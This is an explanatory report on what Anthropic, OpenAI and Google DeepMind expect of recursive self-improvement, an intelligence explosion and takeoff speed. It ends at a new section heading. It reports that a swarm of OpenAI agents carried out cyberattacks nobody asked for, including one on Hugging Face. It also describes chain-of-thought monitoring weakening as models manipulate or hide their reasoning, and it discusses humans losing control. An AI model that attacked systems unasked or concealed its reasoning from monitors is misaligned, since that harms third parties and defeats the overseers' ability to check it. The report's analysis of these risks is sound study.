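# What AI Labs and Safety Organisations Expect of an Intelligence Explosion and Takeoff Speed

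## The meaning of intelligence explosion and takeoff speed

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems do so much AI research that AI improves much faster than it did under human researchers. The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and for decades it was discussed mostly by philosophers, futurists and a few small research groups. Companies that build the most capable AI now discuss it in their published plans. The American developers Anthropic and OpenAI both report that their models do a growing share of their research. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a system that can carry out research projects with little or no human direction.

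Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from about human level at research to far beyond it. It is separate from a timeline, which is the date by which someone expects a stated capability. The far end of takeoff is usually called superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability across most cognitive work. Some writers set the bar higher. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by fourteen researchers at the AI company Google DeepMind, uses the word only for a system more capable than large organisations of people.

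### How the loop works

Developers train an AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model does well at its tasks. Training takes compute, the processing power that developers also need for experiments and for running finished models. Much of AI research is about getting a better model from the available compute. OpenAI's unsigned post *Research acceleration* (2026) divides this work into steps. Researchers design an improvement, write tests for it, build the software to try it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and add the ideas that worked to the main training run.

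The loop starts when models take over some of these steps. Suppose a model rewrites a company's training code so that it runs faster. The company can then try more ideas each week on the same chips. One of those ideas, perhaps also from the model, makes models better at programming for the same amount of training. The company uses that idea to train its next model, then has that model work on the training code.

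Better AI can speed up AI research because a company can run it faster, run more copies of it, and give it harder problems. Genewein and colleagues estimate that, over roughly the past decade, compute per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold a year and spending on chips about 2.5-fold a year, while better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. Multiplied together and rounded down, these figures mean that "effective compute" grows about tenfold a year. The feedback would reach algorithms first, because AI systems can start work on them at once, whereas more chips require factories and electricity. This is the reasoning behind the idea of a software intelligence explosion, which better algorithms alone would drive on a roughly fixed stock of chips.

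The loop in which AI systems repeatedly improve their successors is usually called recursive self-improvement, or RSI. In "full" RSI, the loop runs without human researchers. According to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press explainer, some companies count any feedback from AI into model improvement as RSI, while others count only the fully autonomous kind. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the reporters that the looser kind is already years old, because people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the strict definition, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". RSI can therefore be accurately described as already under way or as years off, depending on the definition.

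### Why it may speed up, hold steady or fade

A feedback loop does not necessarily accelerate. Suppose that each generation of models is twice as good at research as the last, by some measure, and that the first takes twelve months to develop. If each doubling also halves the time to the next one, the generations take 12 months, then 6, then 3, then 1.5, and infinitely many would fit into two years. This is hyperbolic growth. But improvements also get harder to find as the easy ones run out. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, the better researchers only offset the added difficulty, and every generation takes twelve months, which is ordinary exponential growth. If difficulty rises faster still, the generations could take 12 months, then 15, then nearly 19, so progress slows even though AI is doing all the work. The results of formal models of an intelligence explosion depend largely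 on this balance between research ability and difficulty.

Nothing physical grows without limit, so the endless series exists only in the mathematics. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S shape well before the singularity, the point at which the equations would give infinite growth. They also note that nobody knows where the curve would bend, because the automation of AI research has only just begun. An intelligence explosion requires only that the steep middle of the S be long and steep enough to matter.

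The best-understood friction is a bottleneck, a part of the research process that does not speed up and so limits the whole. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law. If AI makes 90% of a job instantaneous and the other 10% takes as long as before, the whole job goes only ten times faster. Anthropic has already had a mild bottleneck in human code review, which became the constraint as its models wrote more code. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a larger share of its researchers' effort, and thinks compute may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink. A company can speed up code review by hiring or automating, but a shortage of chips is harder to get around because testing an idea about training usually requires training a model.

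There is more disagreement about research taste, the judgement about which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. Anthropic concedes that its models still have much worse taste than people, and that adding compute and data might not fix this. But it argues that AI seldom advances through flashes of insight. Architectures like the Transformer, on which all current frontier models rest, arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark makes the same case in *Automating AI Research*, an essay in his personal newsletter (Clark, 2026). He thinks relatively uncreative systems could still improve themselves, only more slowly than creative ones. This is a good argument that AI can improve itself without great creativity, but a weaker one for an intelligence explosion, which depends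 on how fast it improves.

The critic Eryk Salvaggio doubts that AI could keep improving itself for long. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) points out that recent gains owe much to training on tasks with answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and that skill at these may not carry over to the rest of research. He adds that a swarm of agents (models that act on their own over many steps) consists of copies with the same training, which converge on the same ideas when left to themselves. OpenAI's chief scientist gives the first worry some support. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) grants that current methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than ones that are hard to quantify. He nonetheless has a "strong expectation", based on internal results, that the recent pace could last into recursive self-improvement.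 They disagree partly about whether taste is a skill that models will eventually learn. Anthropic leans towards thinking it is, and cites explaining jokes as something models were once bad at and then learned.

### Five questions that get run together

Someone who says that an intelligence explosion is "coming soon" may be answering any of these:

1. Will AI research be automated?
2. By when?
3. How much faster will progress then go?
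4. How far will it go before limits bind?
5. How soon would the wider world feel it?

AI research can be partly automated, since a model may run every experiment while people still choose which ones to run. OpenAI's March 2028 target covers only the timing of automation, and a company could meet it yet see little acceleration afterwards.

Two measures of speedup are often confused. Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a human researcher's output. The acceleration of AI progress is how many times faster models improve than in an earlier period. It is usually smaller than researcher uplift because not all the extra code and experiments lead to better models. OpenAI gives this warning with its own figures on how much its researchers use agents.

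The speed of progress also doesn't determine how far it will go. A tenfold acceleration would produce about five years' worth of progress at the old rate if it lasted six months, and a century's worth if it lasted a decade. Genewein and colleagues add that AI far beyond human level would still not be omnipotent, and that nobody can be certain it would cure ageing, for instance.

Anthropic expects bottlenecks to set the pace of change that most people feel, even if work inside the AI laboratory "runs at the speed of compute". Greater intelligence cannot immediately reveal what a drug does over decades of use, or bring forward an election whose date is set by a constitution. Clark likewise expects slow physical steps, such as drug trials, to hold up fast digital work. Anthropic would also expect major changes in society even if AI abilities stayed at their mid-2026 level, because businesses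 and governments have barely adapted to the AI that already exists. People could therefore experience a great deal of disruption without an intelligence explosion.

A short timeline can be followed by a slow takeoff. Larkfield, an invented company, expects to have an automated AI researcher by the end of 2028. Each round of its research takes ten months. Its staff spend two months thinking, coding and reading results, and eight months waiting for experiments to run on the company's chips. The automated researcher would do the staff's two months of work in an afternoon, but the experiments would still take eight months, so research would move only a quarter faster. If it took ten rounds to get from human-level research to something far beyond it, the takeoff would last more than six years.

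If the automated researcher has excellent research taste and so needs half as many experiments, a round falls to four months and the takeoff to a little over three years, but the timeline doesn't change. Another forecaster might expect no automation before 2045 but plentiful chips by then, and so predict a long timeline with a fast takeoff.

### From Good's paper to a company aim

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

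Good's definition implies that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, but an explosion also requires that machines get better at finding improvements at least as fast as improvements get harder to find. Good therefore states his conclusion with more certainty than his premises support. He also thought the first such machine would come from a better understanding of the human brain or human thought, whereas today's developers have progressed mainly by training ever larger models. SuperintelligenceRecord's *I. J. Good*, a web page on past predictions, quotes his view that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but its failure does not affect his argument about the self-improvement loop.

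Good favoured building the machine, and wrote that human survival depended on its early construction (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*). Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of induction, worked out in 1985 how self-improvement could produce hyperbolic growth, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil later popularised the "Singularity". Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised the term RSI, with the image of a "seed AI" that starts the process, and helped make the explosion Good had hoped for a cause for worry. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, starts from Good's argument and says their Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, aims to reduce the risk of catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky went on to argue with the economist Robin Hanson and the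 AI researcher Paul Christiano about the likely speed of takeoff.

The companies then made building the loop a goal. In an October 2025 livestream, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave dates for an "intern-level" research assistant and then for a full AI researcher, and called these objectives the "core thrust of our research program", according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Pachocki writes that OpenAI focuses its research on RSI because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. The company's alignment researchers work on making AI do what people intend. Their first blog post, OpenAI's *Hello World*, describes their subject as the safe development of increasingly capable AI, "in particular" AI capable of RSI. Start-ups have the same goal. Clark lists Mirendil and Recursive Superintelligence, which had just raised $500 million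 to automate AI research.

Anthropic writes more like a company observing a trend it is part of. In its May 2026 research agenda, the company's in-house Anthropic Institute warned of a possible "intelligence explosion" and asked how to run a "fire drill" for one, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). OpenAI wants to build an automated researcher, the first part of the loop, but this does not commit it to wanting an explosion, and it denies that rapid RSI is "necessarily an outcome we should pursue".

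### Forecasts, targets, scenarios and commitments

A forecast is what someone believes will happen, and events can prove it wrong. A target is what an organisation is trying to achieve, and a company may reasonably set one that it has only an even chance of hitting. A scenario is one way things could go, and the person describing it need not think it likely. A commitment is a promise about conduct, and the test is whether the organisation keeps it when it applies.

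OpenAI's March 2028 date is now a target, but Altman's first wording, "we think it is plausible", was closer to a forecast. Anthropic sets out three scenarios: the trend stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI builds its successors unaided (full RSI). It calls the stall unlikely and the second scenario the likely next stage, so full RSI is not its central prediction.

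Commitments vary in how binding they are. OpenAI promises to respond to any "unacceptable safety risk", slowing or stopping development if necessary, but it decides for itself which risks are unacceptable. A capability threshold, a level of ability that triggers stronger safeguards under a company's safety policy, gives outsiders something more definite to check. In its best-known remark on pausing, Anthropic says it expects, but does not promise, that it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier did the same and systems existed to verify it. Fortune (2026) reported this as Anthropic "urging an industrywide pause".

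It also matters whether a source gives a company's view or an individual's. OpenAI's unsigned post gives the company's view. Pachocki's essay is on the company's website under his own name. He uses "I" for what he expects and "we" for what OpenAI does, and only the "we" statements can safely be read as company policy. *When AI builds itself* has two named authors, Clark and Marina Favaro, but uses "we" for Anthropic throughout, and a footnote distinguishes the company's positions from the quoted staff remarks. The Google DeepMind report is published under its researchers' names and does not state any company plans.

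Press summaries often omit these distinctions. For example, the full headline of besthub.dev's *Will AI Achieve Recursive Self‑Improvement by 2028?* includes the phrase "Anthropic's 60% Forecast", but the 60% is Clark's own estimate, from his personal newsletter. Readers need to check who made such an estimate before treating it as a company's view.

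## Anthropic's published position

Anthropic set out its views on self-improving AI most fully in *When AI builds itself*, an essay of 4 June 2026 by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute. The company expects AI to take over most AI research while people keep choosing its direction. It gives no date for AI that builds its successors unaided, and no figure for how fast progress would then be. Individuals have given dates, chiefly Clark and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, who don't entirely agree.

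Favaro and Clark begin with how Anthropic assigns work to its staff. A new engineer gets a specified task, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal and must find the method, such as working out why a network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide which problems the team should take on. Anthropic's Claude models can now handle the experienced engineer's kind of problem, and they match or beat skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment. They are still much worse at choosing goals, which is what separates them from a model that could design its own successor.

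The essay also cites evidence from METR, an outside nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that models complete on half their attempts, based on how long a skilled person would take. Anthropic reports that this length has been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven. The drop in doubling time is more informative than the doubling itself, because steady doubling would be ordinary exponential growth. A feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but so would a rise in spending on training, and the two can't be distinguished from the trend alone.

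### The three futures

In the first future, progress stalls. The curves may be S-shaped and close to their bend, perhaps because more compute and data cannot produce the judgement that separates a great researcher from a competent one. Further progress would then require a replacement for the Transformer. Alternatively, chips or electricity could run short. Anthropic includes this future "for completeness" and thinks it unlikely, because every ability it can measure has followed the same curve and none has bent yet. This is weak evidence, because the early part of an S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential, even near the bend. A coming shortage of chips would also not show in models' test scores until it had slowed progress.

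Anthropic thinks it is "likely heading into" the second future, in which AI does most of AI development, people set research directions and judge the results, and the gains compound. Anthropic says a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000 with today's models, and in this future could do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

The third scenario is full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic calls it "plausible" if the trends continue and AI acquires the abilities behind transformative human ingenuity. The pace of progress would then depend entirely on compute and on how quickly AI found better ways to use it. People would mostly check the work of a "virtual lab" run by AI systems. The company is least certain about alignment in this scenario. Models might solve the problem themselves or be wise enough to stop, or today's rare misbehaviour might grow more common and harder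 to understand with each generation, until people lost control.

An intelligence explosion doesn't strictly need the third future. If the second future increased research output roughly a hundredfold, AI could improve much faster than before with people still in charge.

### Clark's estimate for 2028

Clark has put odds on the full automation of AI R&D, but Anthropic has not. In his essay in *Import AI 455*, an issue of his newsletter, Clark (2026) gives a "likely chance (60%+)" of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028. He defines this as "an AI system powerful enough that it could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Near the end of the essay, he puts the odds at "~60%" and changes the test to whether "a frontier model is able to autonomously train a successor version of itself". The later test is easier to check because it requires an actual ability rather than a plausible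 one.

In an interview with Axios that week, Clark called it "more likely than not" that by the same date a person could tell an AI system to "make a better version of yourself" and it would do so on its own. This is a harder test than either written one, because a model could train a successor no better than itself.

Clark did not expect full automation of AI research in 2026 and put the chance for 2027 at 30%. He thinks the research needs some creativity, which models had not yet shown in a major way when he wrote in May. But he thought a smaller model, well behind the frontier, might train its successor within a year or two. If full automation hasn't happened by the end of 2028, he would conclude that current methods have some "fundamental deficiency" that only human invention can fix.

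All of these statements are about timing. On speed, Clark said in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* that AI progress "is going to speed up in coming years", but he has not said by how much. A long chain of generations worries him because an alignment technique that was 99.9% accurate would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The calculation assumes that every error carries over and none is corrected, so it illustrates the danger of an unsupervised loop and is not a forecast.

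### How much speed Amdahl's law allows

Favaro and Clark cite Amdahl's law as a reason for caution. Code review is one new bottleneck at Anthropic. Another is that staff working with capable models now come up with far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Favaro and Clark suggest that finding and fixing such bottlenecks may become an organisation's most important skill.

Anthropic also argues that progress would keep accelerating even if Claude never acquired good research taste. It reasons that setting direction is a single-digit percentage of the work, so people who did little else could each steer far more research than before.

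Under the law, if people keep 9% of the work and the rest takes no time, the whole job goes about 11 times faster. If they keep 5%, it goes 20 times faster, and if they keep 1%, 100 times. These gains would be enormous, but each is a maximum that a company can reach only once. For the gains to compound, the human share has to keep shrinking, or each hour of human direction has to achieve more. The hundredfold and thousandfold multipliers in the second future would require people to keep no more than 1% and 0.1% of the work, respectively. It is hard to see how the share could fall that low if models never learned to judge which work was worth doing.

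Even those ceilings assume that experiments take no time, and Anthropic grants that experiments still use compute. The acceleration so far is well below twentyfold. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). This is still a substantial effect, and it supports the company's claim that the loop has begun to matter.

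### Whether research taste will stay human

Anthropic has two replies to the objection that people will keep doing the most important part of research. The first is that most progress is incremental and breakthroughs are rare. This describes how often breakthroughs happen, not how much of the progress depends on them. If the Transformer made a decade of scaling worthwhile, the rarity of such breakthroughs doesn't help a company whose models cannot find the next one.

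Routine research also takes judgement, so taste matters beyond the rare breakthrough. Favaro and Clark themselves describe the daily work as largely a chain of decisions about what to do next, and somebody has to choose what to scale and which fix to try. In his newsletter, Clark is more cautious about what AI can automate. He thinks it can already automate much of AI engineering, "perhaps the entirety", but says it is not yet clear how much of AI research it can. He also says mathematics and computer science may be unusually open to AI invention. AI has solved much harder mathematical problems since he wrote, but that doesn't settle whether the skill carries over to choosing experiments.

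The second reply is that models may learn taste, as they learned to solve linguistic riddles. This reply matters more, because models with taste would no longer be limited by human direction. But good training examples of taste are scarce, because a choice of research direction may take months and a great deal of compute to prove right or wrong, while a trainer can check the answer to a riddle in seconds.

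Anthropic's direct evidence is a test in which models proposed the next step in real research sessions. At moments picked because the researcher had gone astray, its best model beat the researcher 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. Models won only about 20% of the time where the researcher had chosen well. The 20% doesn't show that models lack research taste, since a good choice is hard to beat, but it does mean we can't conclude from the 64% that their taste is better than people's. The improvement over time is better evidence for Anthropic's position, and it makes the second reply credible but doesn't establish it.

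### The pace of everyday life

Anthropic expects much of daily life to continue at its current pace even with full recursive self-improvement. That alone would not immediately change how factories produce things, how markets function or how societies organise themselves, and the essay makes the same point about drug trials and elections.

Of these limits, the wait to see a drug's long-term effects cannot be shortened. People could change an election date, though they have reasons to keep it, and better machines could raise a factory's output. Anthropic thinks robotics might quickly follow recursive self-improvement, and that better AI might make clinical trials more productive. Clark told Axios that today's institutions have "very, very narrow pipes" for new drug candidates, and asked how to widen them before the flood arrives. The claim about daily life is therefore strongest for the first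 years after a takeoff, and weaker once AI starts to ease some of these limits.

### From *Core Views* to a call to slow down

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic wrote that AI might have an impact comparable to the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps starting within the coming decade. Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is mostly about the benefits of "powerful AI", which he defines as a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Amodei (2026) repeats the definition in *The Adolescence of Technology*. In 2024 he thought powerful AI could arrive in as little as one or two years, or take considerably longer.

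In January 2026 Amodei wrote that AI was already substantially accelerating Anthropic's work, and that this loop "may be only 1–2 years away" from the point where one generation of AI autonomously builds the next. He saw a "decent chance" of powerful AI within one to two years and a "very strong chance" within a few. He expected a "century of scientific and economic progress compressed into a decade", which is a tenfold speedup of science and the economy, not of AI itself. He expected many social effects to take a few years longer than the technology, which is why he allowed up to five years for AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs, even though he thought AI more capable than everyone might arrive in one or two.

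At that time he regarded stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, as "fundamentally untenable", because if one company or country held back, others would carry on. He thought that at most "a slight moderation" was possible, in which democracies denied chips to authoritarian states and used some of the resulting lead to build more carefully.

In July, Amodei and several co-founders signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). In September he went further and called for a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked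 for, including one on the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two for alignment work could greatly reduce the risk, and added that progress "will still seem fast".

*Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some observers wondered whether Anthropic was trying to create hype with its June essay, which appeared a week after the company filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. A company about to go public gains from seeming close to a historic breakthrough, but it gains less from telling investors that the whole industry should slow down. A commercial motive therefore explains the June warning better than the September one.

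### Where Anthropic's leaders differ

Amodei leans earlier than Clark on timing. Amodei's range of one to two years, counted from January 2026, ends in January 2028, and Clark thinks full automation is more likely not to have happened by then. The gap may be smaller than it looks, because Amodei's "may be" doesn't give a probability. The Straits Times reported that in late November he still said only that models could become able to build their successors "in the near future".

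Anthropic's published statements also use "recursive self-improvement" in two senses. In June, Favaro and Clark reserved the term for fully autonomous self-improvement, which had not yet happened. In September, Amodei used it for AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that it "is starting to happen" across the industry. Much of the change between the two statements is in the definition, so reading them together could wrongly suggest that Anthropic crossed a threshold over the summer.

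They differ more over pausing. The June essay says it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause, and Clark told CNN that he was in a car with a gas pedal and no brake, as Quartz reported. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The two positions are compatible, since one can want the option to pause without wanting to use it now, but Amodei concentrates on limiting the speed of development. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. This wait hardly affects a company that takes months over each model, but it would matter a great deal if new generations began to arrive every few weeks.

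## OpenAI's published position

OpenAI has published two dates for automating its research: an AI research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Anthropic gives no date, and neither company gives a figure for how fast progress would go afterwards. The fullest account of what OpenAI's leaders expect is *An Alien Mind*, which the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published under his own name on 6 September 2026. He thinks rapid progress could continue but hopes the industry will slow down.

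### Pachocki's argument from compute

Pachocki traces his view to about 2017, when several OpenAI projects kept improving as researchers gave them more computing power. The company then sought much more compute than it had planned, and concentrated on a few methods that could use it. He regards new algorithms largely as discoveries made along the way, and says important ones tend to accompany access to compute.

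He extends the argument to automated research, which he calls "a more dramatic form of scaling intelligence with compute". A company would use its chips to run AI systems that do research, which would lead to better models. He thinks that if development continues on its present path, the next few years will likely bring jumps in ability at least as large as the recent ones, with AI systems increasingly driving their own development.

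Pachocki forecasts sustained progress, which is a weaker claim than an intelligence explosion. He doesn't say how much faster AI would improve once it was doing the research. *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, a commentary posted on the forum LessWrong, says he expects recursive self-improvement "in a few years", but Pachocki himself says only that the recent pace "could be sustained" into recursive self-improvement. He bases this view on internal results that OpenAI has not published, so outsiders can't judge how strong they are.

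Pachocki's emphasis on compute also counts somewhat against a software intelligence explosion. If good algorithms depend on access to compute, a million automated researchers sharing a fixed stock of chips might soon lack the compute to run their experiments. Pachocki expects AI to improve the hardware too, but new chips take time to manufacture. The link between compute and good algorithms isn't conclusive, because the companies with the most compute also tend to employ the most researchers, which may explain their better algorithms.

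### Staying at the frontier while slowing down

Although OpenAI is pursuing self-improvement to stay at the frontier, Pachocki believes no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Pachocki worries about monitoring because OpenAI's main method is becoming less effective. The company reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out as it works, and tries not to reward or penalise that text in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide anything in it. But newer models mix their reasoning with messages that trainers do have to supervise. They are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more reasoning without writing it down. Pachocki expects confidence in monitoring to become a growing bottleneck for AI progress. Unlike a shortage of chips, however, doubts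 about monitoring slow a company only if it acts on them or a government forces it to.

His forecast of what will happen if developers carry on is compatible with his warning about whether they should. He stresses that describing where the research is heading does not mean he favours greatly accelerating it.

The warning is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's strategy. A company that slows down alone may lose its place at the frontier. If no developer takes that risk, they will all race, even if they would all rather go slower. Pachocki therefore wants governments, auditors or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards. But he also says that OpenAI will withhold further scaling on its own if it needs to, and he doesn't say whether it would still do so if that meant falling behind.

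He sees two main options. Developers can steer automated research so that alignment and monitoring improve along with capability and people stay involved, or they can coordinate to slow down until they trust those safeguards. He favours "a combination of both". He doesn't favour simply stopping, because safety methods have often come out of work on more capable models. For example, OpenAI could not have monitored chains of thought before it had models that reasoned in writing. This is a good reason to keep studying capable models, but a weaker one for training much smarter models quickly, since researchers could spend longer on the present generation.

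Pachocki thinks the best argument for speed is that people will need powerful AI to defend themselves against dangerous AI. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this argument circular, because the answer to powerful AI is more powerful AI, and finds it somewhat at odds with the call to slow down. Better defences do help if others will build dangerous systems anyway, so the argument is not strictly circular. But only an aligned model can safely be used for defence, and Pachocki himself complains that alignment remains unsolved. He adds that the need for defences must not become an excuse for recklessness.

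### The targets for 2026 and 2028

OpenAI (2025) announced its two dates in an October livestream with Pachocki and the chief executive, Sam Altman. The intern was to be able to meaningfully speed up the company's researchers by using a large amount of compute. The automated researcher, which Pachocki described as "fully automated", was to deliver larger research projects autonomously.

OpenAI originally defined a research intern by whether it made researchers faster. When OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached the first goal, it instead defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

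The wording of the 2028 goal matters more for takeoff. In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) described it in *Built for broad benefit* as an "internal belief" that AI systems "may" by then do "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research in tandem with its staff. In September the company described an automated researcher that works under human supervision. Such a system could still run whole projects by itself, so OpenAI did not withdraw the original goal in either statement. But the June version requires much less automation. If "a significant fraction" meant half, and people did the other half at their current speed, research would go at most twice as fast. A fully automated researcher would remove that limit, and compute would then be the more likely constraint.

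OpenAI presented the dates as targets to plan around and gave no odds of meeting them. Pachocki said in the livestream that the company "may be quite wrong" about them, and Altman added that it had missed goals "miserably" before. Altman thought a defined goal was more useful than a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) because people now use that term to mean too many things.

The Information nonetheless called the dates a "very specific prediction". Altman came close to making one when he told viewers that he thought the research would succeed, and that OpenAI would then need much more than the $1.4 trillion of computing infrastructure it had already committed to. But he did not predict that the research would succeed by March 2028.

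Pachocki also said it was possible that superintelligence was less than a decade away. He meant systems smarter than all of us "on a large number of critical axes", which need not cover most cognitive work. If OpenAI met its 2028 target, his timeline would be consistent with a takeoff of a few months or of more than seven years, so the two dates are weak evidence of the takeoff speed OpenAI expects.

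### A preference for slow takeoff

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, a 2023 OpenAI post by Sam Altman, favours a gradual transition to AGI because it would give people and institutions time to adapt. It defines AGI as AI systems that are "generally smarter than humans". The full text, reproduced on the Alignment Forum as *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, adds that "many of us" thought short timelines and a slow takeoff were the safest combination.

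One reason OpenAI gave for favouring early AGI was that developers might find it easier to coordinate. The other was compute overhang, a stock of chips that builds up before anyone has the algorithms to make full use of it. If AGI came late, its developers could immediately run it on an enormous number of chips, and progress might suddenly speed up. If it came early, they would have to wait for more chips, and the slower takeoff would give researchers time to learn from experiments how to make AI safe.

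A commenter on the forum copy objected that the release of ChatGPT had intensified the race between developers, so OpenAI had shortened timelines while making coordination harder. The commenter also suspected the company of rationalising what it already wanted to do. OpenAI's later building plans also weaken the overhang argument. In the 2025 livestream, Altman said the company had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing infrastructure and hoped eventually to build one gigawatt a week. At that rate, even an early AGI could have a vast stock of chips to run on.

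OpenAI preferred a slow takeoff without clearly predicting one. In the 2023 post, it said progress might continue for a long time at the rate of the previous decade. But if AI speeds up its own progress, OpenAI expected the change to happen "pretty quickly in the final stages", even after a slow start.

### Altman's smooth curve

Altman told Reddit users in early 2025 that he found a fast takeoff "more plausible" than he had a couple of years earlier, according to Maginative's *Key Takeaways from OpenAI's Reddit AMA*. That June, he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his personal blog, that "the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025). He meant that existing AI tools were helping people build better AI, which he called "a larval version of recursive self-improvement". Takeoff usually means a later stage that starts when AI reaches about human level at research, so someone could accept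 everything Altman described and still think takeoff had not begun.

*Past the event horizon* (Kahn, 2025) places Altman in the slow, "or at least, slowish", takeoff camp because of his essay's title. Much of the essay fits that reading. Altman describes progress as "one smooth curve" that looks vertical ahead and flat behind, and he expects it to feel manageable to live through. But a smooth curve can still be steep, and Altman also considers what would follow if researchers could do a decade's work in a year or in a month. The first would be a tenfold acceleration and the second a 120-fold acceleration, which few people would call slow.

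OpenAI has shifted from expecting AGI to arrive in one dramatic moment to seeing it as a continuous process, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Pachocki made a similar point in the livestream, but added that the milestones had been getting closer together, from chess to Go to natural language to mathematics. If that pattern is real, the process is accelerating as well as continuous.

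OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025) described current systems as "more like 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%". The company inferred this from the systems' success at hard intellectual competitions rather than measuring it, and the missing part could easily be the hardest. OpenAI expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones from 2028, but thought daily life would still feel "surprisingly constant".

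The post also describes two schools of thought. In one, AI spreads like earlier technologies, and society adapts with the usual tools of public policy. In the other, superintelligence develops at a speed "humanity has not seen before", and ordinary regulation cannot do much. OpenAI thought the first approach suited AI at around the level that existed then. It recommended also preparing for the second possibility by working closely with several governments, but didn't say how likely that possibility was.

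### More urgency in 2026

Altman sounded more alarmed in February 2026. According to Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world “not prepared” as AGI feels close* (2026), he told an audience in New Delhi that AI was advancing faster than he had anticipated and that the world was not prepared. In June he and Pachocki wrote that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". They again did not say how fast that progress would be.

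By July, Altman was telling a podcast that "we are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*). Brian Jackson of Info-Tech Research Group disagreed because AI was not yet setting its own goals or sustaining itself. Altman defines the singularity much more loosely. He wrote in 2025 that it happens "bit by bit", and he thinks it can begin while people remain in control and life seems normal. Almost any new AI ability could count as a sign of such a singularity, so his remark is weak evidence of a fast takeoff.

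In August, Sam Altman said that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines", referring to how quickly the economy changes, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. He had expected AI to disrupt businesses soon after GPT-4 came out in 2023, but people kept buying from the same companies. He still thought that AI models, by then about as smart as the smartest people, were about to overtake them.

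In September 2026 OpenAI was blunter about safety than before. It reported "strong progress" towards an automated researcher, but wrote that it did not yet know a safe way to reach "aligned, full RSI" and could not assume that safety work would keep pace. It had also paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. The 2023 post had already said that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical junctures, and the November 2025 post had asked whether the whole field should do so as it neared self-improvement. OpenAI says that whether and how to proceed must depend on its ability to preserve human control and on "informed democratic choices", but it doesn't say who would make those choices or how they would bind the company.

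## Google DeepMind and the other developers

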